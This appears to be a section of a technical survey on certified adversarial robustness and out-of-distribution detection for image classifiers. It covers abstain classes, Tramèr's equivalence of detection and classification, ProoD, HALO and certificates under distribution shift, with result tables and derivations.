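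Several abstain classes are equivalent to a single one preceded by an extra layer that takes their maximum. But the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) usually get looser with every layer, so keeping the classes separate can make the network easier to verify. In a two-dimensional example with 400 points, IBP failed to verify 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain classes and 21 for a three-layer network with one.

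On CIFAR-10 with a shallow network, certified accuracy rose with the number of abstain classes up to four, then fell, and was lower with ten than with one. Baharlouei and colleagues found that several of the classes caught the same attacked images. They added a penalty for abstain classes that contribute too little to the proofs, which made ten classes about as good as four. They report gains in certified accuracy of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single abstain class.

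These gains come with lower clean accuracy in their tests of deeper networks on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages of test images, and the last column is the percentage on which a 100-step attack at a radius of 8/255 failed.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, no abstain class | 49.49 | 34.77 |
| One abstain class | 44.40 | 36.37 |
| Several abstain classes | 43.56 | 39.71 |

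Moving from IBP to a network with several abstain classes lowers clean accuracy by six points and raises accuracy under attack by five, even though the second measure now counts rejections as successes. The comparison with newer classifiers is no more favorable to the detector. In tests by Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP had a clean accuracy of 54.28% and gave the correct label on 36.02% of attacked images at this radius. Its clean accuracy is eleven points higher than that of the network with several abstain classes, and its accuracy under attack is less than four points lower. The architectures and attacks differ, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

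For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4, the attack succeeded on 6.68% of images with IBP and on 3.91% with several abstain classes. The error rate on clean images rose from 2.27% with IBP to 4.97% with the abstain classes.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that a tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable in a simpler setting, where a classifier chooses between two hypotheses and an adversary can perturb the observations. Performance and robustness, as the paper defines them, conflict whatever region the classifier abstains in. For more than two classes, the paper's evidence is numerical and comes from experiments on handwritten digits.

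An abstain certificate also does not cover unrelated inputs. Training uses attacked versions of in-distribution images, and the proof covers only the balls around those images. The network can still label a chimpanzee "dog", whether or not the image has been attacked. Baharlouei and colleagues suggest using multiple abstain classes to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but their experiments do not test this.

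### Detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered pictures, instead of recovering their correct labels, increases the achievable robust radius by at most a factor of two if computing time is unlimited.

His theorem applies to detectors that meet the same standard as the abstain certificate. The detector must label the original image $x$ correctly, and at every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$ it must either give the correct label or reject. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at radius $\epsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

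1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any point within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector does not reject, and use the label of that point.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat{x}$, a distance of at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because the original image $x$ is within the search radius and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different point, but that point is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. At that distance the detector either gives the correct label or rejects the input, and the search has excluded rejected points, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

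Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. Its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images near a boundary between classes.

Both constructions are impractical because they require an exhaustive search of a ball for each input, but they use the original network unchanged and need no additional training data. Tramèr argues that data currently limits robust classification more than computing power does, so a claim of strong detection deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about classification.

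He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an $l_2$ radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best available classifier reached 30% at that radius. Another detector was reported to be robust on handwritten digits at a radius of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed for the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

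The certified results available in 2021 fit the factor of two closely. The abstain-class network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255, counting rejections of attacked images as successes. A certified classifier without rejection reached 39% at 4/255. At double those radii, 16/255 and 8/255, the figures were 32% and 33%. The 37% is slightly above the 36.37% accuracy under attack in the later comparison. A single network's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under attack, so the two figures presumably come from different training runs.

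Tramèr gives the certified comparison less weight than the others. Anyone with unlimited computing time could certify an empirically robust classifier by checking every point in the ball, so it would not be surprising if an inefficient method certified more than current methods do. The close match is still evidence that abstention mainly extends the radius and does little to improve accuracy at half that radius.

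The theorem also implies that known limits on robust classifiers apply to detectors, but only at twice the radius. Tramèr's text states this consequence at half the radius, which his theorem does not support. For the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a direct argument shows that their bound also holds for detectors at the original radius, which is a stronger result than the theorem gives. The attack makes inputs from one class look exactly like clean inputs from the other, so a detector that rejects the attacked inputs also rejects the clean ones and loses accuracy on them, just as it would by mislabelling them.

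Tramèr's result does not bound how well a detector can identify unrelated inputs. He measures error as an average over in-distribution images, and his construction requires each image to have a correct label and an accepted point nearby. The construction doesn't apply to an image of a chimpanzee, for example, because none of the CIFAR-10 classes is a correct label for it.

A system can resist forced acceptance without being a robust classifier. Suppose we take an ordinary classifier and add a rule that rejects every point in the balls around unrelated images. As long as no in-distribution image lies in those balls, the system perfectly resists forced acceptance and keeps its clean accuracy. Around an image of a dog, however, it may be as fragile as any ordinary classifier, and a search for accepted points nearby could easily find one labeled "truck". ProoD's small loss of accuracy is therefore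 compatible with the theorem, because ProoD does not certify the label of an altered dog image.

### How much detection a robust classifier already provides

The RobustBench classifier resisted forced acceptance fairly well without any training for it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues examined whether this is enough, starting with a two-dimensional toy problem. Two squares in the middle represent two classes, and two in opposite corners represent unrelated inputs. The squares are far enough apart that perfect robustness is possible.

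Four small networks were trained with outlier exposure. The first was trained without attacks, the second with attacks on inputs from the two classes, the third with attacks on the unrelated inputs, and the fourth with attacks on both. Each network became robust only around the kinds of input that were attacked in training. The second, for example, gave the correct class everywhere around the in-distribution squares but accepted some slightly altered unrelated inputs as in-distribution.

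HALO trains an image classifier with a two-part loss. For an in-distribution image, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for the largest change in the class probabilities that an attack can cause. For an unrelated image, the first part instead favours equal probabilities for all classes, and the penalty stays the same. Attacks during training therefore tend to reduce confidence on in-distribution images and raise it on unrelated ones.

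A third term is meant to preserve accuracy. It moves an in-distribution image twice as far as the attack did and trains the network to assign the moved image the same label that an ordinary network gives the attacked image. This discourages the network from keeping its output constant well beyond the intended radius. Lyons Keenan and colleagues included the term because earlier work had found that more accurate classifiers are usually better at detecting unfamiliar classes.

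The table compares HALO with other methods on CIFAR-10 under 40-step attacks at an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255. It gives average AUCs in percent over five collections of unrelated images. TRADES trains only for robust classification. ALOE, like HALO, attacks both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images during training, but it replaces the clean loss with the loss under attack. ATD adds a separate detector that reads the internal features of a robust classifier.

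| Method | No attack | Forced rejection | Forced acceptance | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.6 | 10.4 | 59.7 | 0.2 |
| TRADES | 76.1 | 61.5 | 63.4 | 48.6 |
| ALOE | 77.6 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 34.9 |
| ATD | 85.7 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 39.6 |
| HALO | 90.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 58.8 |

The averages exclude a sixth dataset, MNIST, on which ATD scored between 95% and 100% even under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's detector overfitted to such simple images.

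ATOM's results show that forced rejection is a real danger. ATOM trains only against attacks on unrelated images, and its AUC falls from 96.6% to 10.4% when the attacker alters in-distribution images instead. ProoD's detector is also protected against only one of these two kinds of attack, though the experiment did not include it.

TRADES complicates the conclusion from the toy problem. It uses no unrelated images in training, yet it withstands both attacks better than ALOE, which trains against both. Robustness learned on photographs of dogs and trucks evidently carries over to other photographs to some extent, perhaps because they share many features. The toy problem has no such shared features. But TRADES is about 20 points behind outlier exposure in clean detection.

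ATD is the closest of these methods to a robust detector combined with a robust classifier. Its AUC is almost ten points higher than TRADES's on clean images and 3.5 points higher under forced acceptance. It is slightly lower under forced rejection, and nine points lower when the attacker alters both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. The two methods train their classifiers differently, so the detector may not account for all of these differences.

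The underlying classifier's quality appears to matter at least as much. In another experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ATD's classifier with more images and for 400 passes over the data instead of 50. ATD's average over the same five collections rose by 9 to 12 points under each kind of attack. HALO also improved under single attacks and stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin.

HALO has the best result in every column that involves an attack. Its lead over ALOE shows that including both attacks in training is not enough, and that the balance between clean and robust losses also matters. Performance also depends on the weights on the two robustness penalties. Each attack had its own best range, and performance fell noticeably outside it. Among three well-tuned settings, however, the average AUC under either attack varied by less than one point.

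An attack on both sides is much harder to withstand because the two images in each pair can together move twice the radius towards each other. Under this attack, even HALO ranked the in-distribution image higher in only 58.8% of pairs. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, no method exceeded 50%. All of these figures are upper limits on worst-case performance. Gradient-free attacks did less damage to HALO than gradient-based ones, and adding steps hardly strengthened the attack, but neither test rules out a better attack.

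HALO also loses accuracy by making classification robust. Giving more weight to unrelated images improved detection but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Giving more weight to robustness shifted the trade-off further toward robust accuracy and away from clean accuracy.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A detector cannot restore the accuracy of a robust classifier, so some researchers pair the robust classifier with an ordinary one. Müller, Balunović and Vechev proposed such a pairing in *Certify or Predict* (2021). Baharlouei and colleagues list their method among the ways to improve both clean and certified accuracy.

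In a routing system, a selector sends each image either to a certified network or to an accurate one. Suppose the certified network can prove its label on 35 of 100 images. The selector sends those 35 and 5 others to the certified network, which labels 38 of the 40 correctly. The accurate network labels 54 of the remaining 60 correctly. The system's clean accuracy is 92%, and its certified accuracy can be as high as 35%. A single network with certified accuracy near 35% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of only about 55%.

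The example assumes an excellent selector, and the proof has to cover the selector too. If an attacker can get a dog photograph sent to the accurate network, the certified network's proof no longer protects the photograph. A certificate requires either that the selector's choice stays the same throughout the ball or that both networks provably give the correct label. The selector needs a guarantee that its choice stays the same around in-distribution images, and ProoD's one-sided detector does not provide one.

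Mixing avoids a hard choice by averaging the probabilities of both networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite work by Bai, Anderson and colleagues on adaptive smoothing, which combines an ordinary and a robust classifier in this way. With a fixed weight $\alpha$ on the robust network,

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x).$$

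Suppose the robust network provably gives the true class a lead of at least $m$ over every other class throughout the ball. In the worst case, the attacker makes the accurate network 100% certain of a wrong class. The true class still leads in the mixture if

$$\alpha m > 1-\alpha, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha > \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

For a lead of 0.5, the robust network's weight $\alpha$ has to be above two thirds. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the accurate network can still correct mistakes that the robust network makes with low confidence. If the robust network gives an unaltered dog photograph 45% for "cat" and 35% for "dog", and the accurate network gives 1% and 98%, the mixture gives "dog" 54% and "cat" 32%. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. If the weight varies from image to image, the attacker may be able to change it,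 so the condition has to hold for the lowest weight the attacker can cause.

A mixed classifier could replace the robust one in ProoD, because the cap on unrelated images does not depend on the classifier. It might also raise the guaranteed AUC. If the robust network gives a dog 80% and the accurate one gives it 99%, a mixture with $\alpha = 0.7$ gives it 86%, which would lift the dog's joint confidence above the caps of more unrelated images. Meinke and colleagues tested only the purely robust classifier, so the size of any gain is unknown. An attacker could still force rejection by lowering the detector's score.

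## Whether guarantees carry over to distributions absent from training

No training set can include every kind of image a detector will receive. GOOD and ProoD use one large collection of photographs as training examples of what to reject, but a deployed system may receive drawings, scans or images from a camera built after training.

A certificate computed on a picture from a distribution absent from training is as valid as any other, because interval bounds depend only on the network's weights and the picture. Training only affects whether the bound is low enough to be useful. For example, the upper bounds that GOOD's digit classifier gives for handwritten letters are correct but so high that they rule out almost nothing.

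Whether guarantees carry over depends on how often new inputs receive useful certificates, which has to be measured. A test on 1,000 images from one collection estimates the guaranteed AUC for further images from that collection with a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, but this error bound does not apply to a different collection. Shifted inputs pose a further difficulty because a proof that the label stays constant is useful only if the label is correct.

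### Unrelated images from new collections

Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD on held-out images from OpenImages, the out-distribution used in training, and on many datasets absent from training. The table gives AUCs in percent for the CIFAR-10 model at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01.

| Unrelated images | Clean AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held out | 99.8 | 47.7 |
| Tiny Images | 93.8 | 57.5 |
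| Places365 (scenes) | 99.9 | 58.7 |
| Textures | 99.9 | 57.6 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 97.1 | 56.4 |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 99.2 | 82.2 |
| LSUN (scenes), resized | 97.1 | 57.7 |
| Uniform noise | 99.9 | 35.0 |

The guarantees are about as strong or stronger on photographs from collections absent from training. The guaranteed AUC is higher against house numbers and classrooms than against OpenImages, the training collection. CIFAR-100, at 46.1%, is the only collection of real images on which it is lower, by less than two points. For Restricted ImageNet, the guaranteed AUC is 50.1% on held-out images from the training out-distribution and between 57.5% and 67.4% on flowers, cars and aircraft.

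One reason may be that the detector never fitted OpenImages closely. On its own, it separates unaltered OpenImages photographs from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of only 64.8%. When a small network relies on a few simple features, little of its performance is specific to its training collection, so its performance drops little on other collections.

Clean detection carries over less well. ProoD's clean AUC falls from 99.8% on OpenImages to 93.8% on Tiny Images and 89.8% on CIFAR-100, and outlier exposure shows almost the same drop. Part of the near-perfect score on OpenImages may come from the way the researchers shrank large photographs to CIFAR's size. ProoD also detects Places365 and the textures almost perfectly, and those images needed shrinking too.

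On most datasets, the guaranteed AUC is close to the AUC measured under attack. For uniform noise, however, the guaranteed AUC is 35.0%, while attacks lowered the AUC only to 94.7%. Either the interval bounds are loose around noise or the attacks are weak there. Meinke and colleagues suspect that the attacks are weak.

All these results come from standard test collections, most of which look very different from CIFAR-10, so they may not hold for images that resemble it more closely. The digit classifier of Bitterwolf and colleagues had strong guarantees for photographs but almost worthless ones for letters. The strength of the guarantees probably depends more on how similar the new images are to those in the task than on whether they appeared in training.

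### Replacing the images to reject

Another way to test whether guarantees carry over is to change the out-distribution used in training. Meinke and colleagues report results for Tiny Images and OpenImages. Each cell in the table gives the AUC in percent, with Tiny Images first and OpenImages second, again for CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 0.01.

| Unrelated test images | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed | GOOD-80, guaranteed |
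|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.0 → 89.8 | 41.9 → 46.1 | 42.5 → 47.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.5 → 98.3 | 48.8 → 53.3 | 37.5 → 43.4 |
| Classrooms | 99.6 → 100.0 | 47.6 → 58.3 | 55.2 → 70.6 |
| Smoothed noise | 99.7 → 99.9 | 55.8 → 38.2 | 57.3 → 72.9 |

The clean AUC against CIFAR-100 falls by six points, which casts doubt on some earlier results. Even with the CIFAR images removed, Tiny Images comes from the same source as both CIFAR datasets and went through the same processing. CIFAR-100 is therefore hardly a new distribution for a classifier trained to reject Tiny Images.

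The benefit of outlier exposure depends on which unrelated images are used in training. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, outlier exposure with Tiny Images raises the AUC from 90.0% to 96.1%, while OpenImages raises it only to 91.1%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with OpenImages gives 77.4%, slightly less than the 77.7% from ordinary training without unrelated images.

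The guarantees against real images do not depend on this relationship, since they are higher with OpenImages. ProoD's gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Over five training runs with Tiny Images, the standard deviation of its guaranteed AUC was 0.8 points against CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points against classrooms.

The detector does not explain the gains either, since its own guaranteed AUC falls from 61.0% to 57.1% against CIFAR-100 and changes by less than a point on house numbers and classrooms. The classifier is a more likely cause. Training on the dogs and trucks in Tiny Images makes it less confident about real CIFAR-10 images. If OpenImages contains fewer close lookalikes, in-distribution images keep a higher joint confidence and exceed more of the certified caps. Meinke and colleagues do not test this explanation. On smoothed noise, however, the detector's guaranteed AUC drops from 71.5%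 to 49.7%, which accounts for ProoD's loss there.

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the training collection also changes the bias shift. The selection rule picks a shift of 1 with Tiny Images and 5 with OpenImages. If the detector's probability for an unrelated image is certified to be at most 0.3 before the shift, the cap on confidence is about 54% with a shift of 1 and 98.5% with a shift of 5. The guaranteed AUC against house numbers is therefore lower with OpenImages (19.7%) than with Tiny Images (33.9%). A user who switches collections can lose much of a guarantee because of the bias shift alone, even if the detector is just as good.

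GOOD-80's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 also falls, from 90.13% with Tiny Images to 87.39% with OpenImages. The first figure comes from the original trained model and the second from a network that Meinke and colleagues trained themselves, so retraining may explain some of the difference. ProoD's accuracy falls only from 95.47% to 94.99%.

### A larger radius than in training

An attacker may use a larger radius than the one used in training. Interval bounds can be computed for any radius after training, because the same two passes through the network work with wider starting intervals. Meinke and colleagues recomputed the guarantees at 8/255, about three times the training radius of 0.01. For comparison, the last column gives the adversarial AUC of ATOM, which trains on attacked images and has no certificate. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

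| Unrelated images | ProoD, guaranteed | GOOD-80, guaranteed | ATOM, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.1 → 39.2 | 47.1 → 37.5 | 21.7 → 1.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.3 → 46.9 | 43.4 → 38.6 | 24.1 → 1.5 |
| Classrooms | 58.3 → 50.2 | 70.6 → 57.6 | 20.1 → 0.2 |
| Smoothed noise | 38.2 → 30.4 | 72.9 → 61.1 | 73.2 → 9.6 |

ProoD keeps most of its guarantee, while ATOM loses almost all of its robustness. Even the CIFAR-100 version of ATOM, which had resisted attacks well at 0.01, falls from 50.3% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10 images.

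The decline may be gradual because the gap between the clean and guaranteed AUC of ProoD's detector grows roughly in proportion to the radius. Against CIFAR-100, the gap is 5.8 points at a radius of 0.01 and 18.8 points at 8/255. Interval bounds scale this way as long as few additional neurons switch from off to on, because each input interval is about 3.1 times as wide at the larger radius and every linear layer preserves that ratio. In a network without tight bounds, the effect of an attack is not limited in this way, since a slightly larger ball may contain a point of very high confidence.

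The losses are larger on high-resolution images. For Restricted ImageNet, the guaranteed AUC falls from 57.5% to 42.8% against flowers and from 67.4% to 57.0% against aircraft.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

A classifier should label shifted inputs correctly rather than give them low confidence. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested whether certified labels hold under such a shift. They used PACS, a dataset which has the same object classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained smoothed classifiers on three styles and certified them on the fourth, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

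For pixel perturbations, the average certified radius of a standard 50-layer network was about 6% lower in the unseen style. Alhamoud and colleagues describe this average as covering only correctly classified images, so an image that the network misclassifies in the new style drops out of the average instead of lowering it. The small decrease therefore does not show that robustness transferred almost completely.

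The measured drop in average certified radius can depend heavily on whether the average includes misclassified images. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 familiar images correctly, with an average radius of 0.5, and 60 of 100 shifted images correctly, with an average radius of 0.4. Among correctly classified images, the average radius falls by 20%. If every wrong answer counts as a radius of zero, the average over all 100 images falls by 47%, from 0.45 to 0.24.

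The 6% reduction in radius leaves out misclassified images, and accuracy under noise gives an idea of their effect. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, networks trained on noisy images classified 91.37% of images correctly in the familiar styles and 75.05% in the unseen one, a relative loss of 18%. If the radius for images still classified correctly also shrinks by 6%, an average radius that counts misclassified images as zero would fall by roughly 23%.

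Tolerance to noise carried over well. At a standard deviation of 0.5, training on noisy images raised accuracy from 23.59% to 86.38% in the familiar styles and from 21.17% to 68.70% in the unseen one. Tolerance to rotation carried over less well. In the strongest rotation test, training on rotated images raised accuracy by 20 points in the familiar styles but only about 4 in the unseen one. The weaker transfer matters because Alhamoud and colleagues also certified models against rotations, shifts and changes of scale, by randomizing the angle or size of the change instead of the pixels.

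Visual similarity did not predict how well certificates carried over. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, photographs were the furthest from the other three styles, yet certificates transferred best to them. For certificates against small translations, the average radius was even larger on the unseen photographs than on the training styles. Pre-training may explain this. If the researchers started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, as in their other experiments, it had already seen more than a million photographs.

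Their experiments with adversarial training provide more complete results, but no proofs. The table covers attacks at an $l_\infty$ radius of 2/255. Its last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the percentage of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, familiar | Clean accuracy, unseen | Survive attack, familiar | Survive attack, unseen |
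|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83 | 75.29 | 82 | 75 |
| OfficeHome | 72.04 | 52.19 | 73 | 65 |
| VLCS | 79.70 | 69.15 | 74 | 68 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.62 | 27.53 | 74 | 14 |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.31 | 91.41 | 87 | 67 |

On the first three datasets, most of the loss comes from misclassified inputs. When the network classifies an input from the new setting correctly, its prediction is nearly as robust as before. On TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife pictures from different locations, both accuracy and robustness collapse.

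CAMELYON17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, used to train networks to detect tumours. After training on four hospitals, the network lost only four points of clean accuracy at the fifth, but its accuracy under attack fell by 22 points, from 83.33% to 61.04%. Certified accuracy for pixel perturbations also fell, by four times as much as on PACS. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy on its own images would miss this loss of robustness.

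Alhamoud and colleagues compared two forms of adversarial training on four datasets at two perturbation radii. In seven of the eight comparisons, the method that resisted attacks better in the training domains also resisted them better in the unseen domain. The exception was OfficeHome at 4/255, where results varied widely between runs.

The loss of accuracy also carried over to unseen distributions. On the unseen PACS style, ordinary training reached 80.24%, while the two robust methods reached 75.29% and 72.32%. On TerraIncognita, robust training lowered accuracy at the unseen location by more than 16 points. These results do not support the hope that robust features will also help with unfamiliar pictures.

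### Fog and frost

Results on corrupted photographs are less favourable to smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) certified smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, fell by more than half on the worst group of corruptions.

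Fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness and contrast alter an image mainly at low spatial frequencies, so the change varies slowly across the picture. The classifiers performed much better on high-frequency corruptions, such as pixel noise and compression artefacts. SmoothAdv and MACER, two training methods that improve certificates on clean images, had the same weakness on low-frequency corruptions as plain training with noise.

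To check whether the pattern depended on the choice of corruptions, Sun and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the images, one frequency at a time, each with an $l_2$ norm of 4. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for all three methods at low and middle frequencies but was much larger at high frequencies.

The noise used in smoothing probably causes this imbalance. Natural images have little energy at high frequencies, so Gaussian noise obscures fine detail first. A classifier trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes and shading, which fog changes. Networks trained for empirical robustness kept a high accuracy on every group of corruptions, so the corrupted images still contain enough information to be classified accurately.

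More varied training images help certified robustness carry over to shifted data. Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix, which randomly changes the strength and position of the wave patterns that make up each training image, and combined it with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on different versions of the same image. The combination improved certified robustness over other training methods by an average of 18.3% on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on those of CIFAR-100. They warn that standard sets of corruptions may over-represent some frequencies, so a method can rank well on one set and poorly on another.

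### A certificate for a whole distribution

All the results on shifted inputs so far were measured after the shift. Proving a guarantee beforehand requires a limit on how far the shift can go. Kumar and colleagues, who had earlier certified confidence scores, give such a proof in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022).

Take a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an image once and returns the base classifier's answer. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that this answer is correct. If the image moves by an $l_2$ distance $d$ and keeps its class, the two clouds of noisy copies still overlap, and the probability can change by at most

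$$\psi(d) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

Now let every image in the distribution move by its own distance. The average of $h$ is the classifier's expected accuracy, and it falls by at most the average of $\psi(d)$. Because the curve $\psi$ flattens as $d$ grows, this average is never larger than $\psi$ at the average distance $D$. Hence

$$\text{accuracy after the shift} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy before} - \psi(D).$$

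With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a starting accuracy of 80%, accuracy remains at least 64% if the images move by 0.2 on average, and at least 12% if they move by 1 on average. Some images may move much further than the average, which a certificate with a fixed radius for each image would not allow.

To apply the bound to two distributions, one pairs each original image with a shifted image of the same class so as to minimize the average distance between them. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance. The pairing need not reflect how the shift came about, but each class must make up the same proportion of both distributions.

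The main difficulty is that ordinary shifts are large in pixel distance. Raising every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 makes it only slightly brighter, but moves it by an $l_2$ distance of about 5.5. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed accuracy is then zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore also randomize the transformation itself, for example by changing the brightness by a random amount, and measure the shift in the units of that transformation. If the random change has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the average brightness shift is 0.1, $\psi$ is about 0.20, so an accuracy of 80% cannot fall below about 60%.

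This guarantee covers only transformations that the developer has named, and it requires a limit on their average size. At a new hospital, staining, scanners and patients may all differ, and nobody knows in advance how large the shift will be. The developer can then use the bound only to calculate how much accuracy would remain for each possible size of shift.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A deployed system has no labels, so it can check whether an answer is stable but not whether it is correct. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), Franco, Lorenz and colleagues examined whether stability can be used as a proxy for correctness. They certified the predictions of small networks and counted the correct and incorrect certified predictions separately.

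On ordinary test images, requiring a certificate helps filter out wrong answers. In experiments with traffic signs, requiring one at a small radius reduced correct answers from about 90% to 80% of all images, and wrong answers from about 8% to 2%. The error rate among the remaining answers fell from about 8% to just over 2%. Misclassified images often lie close to a boundary between classes, where a small change can flip the answer.

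As a distribution shift lowers a network's accuracy, the certified radius becomes a less reliable indicator of whether an answer is correct. Franco and colleagues measured how well the radius separates correct from incorrect answers, using an AUC where 50% means no separation. For an ordinary convolutional network, the AUC was 85.7% on unaltered signs, 79.7% on blurred ones and 69.0% on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees. After strong changes of scale, the AUC was 50.9% and the network's accuracy was 38.6%, so the radius was almost useless for identifying correct answers, and about six in ten certified answers were likely to be wrong. Adversarial training raised the AUC after scaling only to 54.4%.

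For unrelated inputs, Franco and colleagues prove that stability can even increase with strangeness. Their theorem builds on the result of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along almost any path away from the origin. In the final region, each logit at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The lead of the top class $k$ over another class $t$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but a perturbation of $l_\infty$ radius $\epsilon$ can reduce it by at most $\epsilon\,\|v_k - v_t\|_1$, which does not grow. As long as the ball stays inside the region, the answer is therefore certifiable up to the radius

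$$\epsilon = \frac{\alpha\,(v_k - v_t)\cdot x + a_k - a_t}{\|v_k - v_t\|_1},$$

taken for whichever class $t$ gives the smallest value. With a slope difference of 0.2, a norm of 4 and equal constants, the radius is 0.5 at $\alpha = 10$ and 5 at $\alpha = 100$. Franco and colleagues observed this linear growth in an experiment. Real images rarely get so far from the data, as they acknowledge, so the theorem does not settle what happens with photographs.

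One set of experiments with photographs used a traffic-sign classifier's largest certified radius as a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For networks trained with adversarial examples or noise, the AUC against CIFAR-10 was between 55% and 60%, slightly below that of ordinary confidence. After outlier exposure, it fell to 18.9%, meaning that the unrelated photograph had a larger certified radius than the traffic sign in about four out of five pairs. Confidence separated the same images with an AUC of 97.9%.

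Outlier exposure trains the network to return nearly equal logits for all unrelated inputs, and a nearly constant function is easy to certify. Suppose that one of ten classes has a logit 0.02 higher than the other nine throughout the ball around a photograph of a chimpanzee. The confidence is 10.2%, close to the minimum of 10%, but the verifier certifies the prediction because the top class never changes. This is probably why the two scores disagree so strongly. A system that accepts every certified answer would accept the photograph, even though a confidence threshold would have correctly rejected it.

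A stable wrong answer is also harder to detect. If a network calls a snow-covered stop sign a speed limit, slightly different frames from the same camera may produce different labels, and the disagreement can alert the rest of the system. If the error is stable throughout the certified ball, every frame within it gets the same wrong label. The unaltered picture produces the mistake without an attacker, and a larger certified radius only means that more pictures share it. Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs. That would help with the chimpanzee. But the stop sign still belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so the detector should accept it, and the certificate then gives no reason to doubt the label.

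## Whether the guarantees are strong enough to act on

A deployed detector applies one threshold to every input, while the AUC averages over all possible thresholds. A guarantee can therefore seem good on average but be useless at the chosen threshold. For example, when ProoD's threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, its certificates guarantee the rejection of only 0.1% of attacked CIFAR-100 images.

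### Guarantees at a single threshold

The table gives false positive rates at 95% from Meinke and colleagues, in percent, at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01. Lower is better.

| Task | Unrelated images | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | Detector alone, no attack | Detector alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.9 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 9.1 | 100 | 76.9 | 84.9 |
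| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.0 | 100 | 76.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 0.0 | 100 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5 | 100 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.5 | 100 | 51.0 | 67.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.0 | 100 | 51.7 | 63.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smoothed noise | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At this threshold, attacks got ProoD to accept at least 98.7% of the unrelated images in every collection in the table, so a tighter proof would not make its guarantees strong enough to act on.

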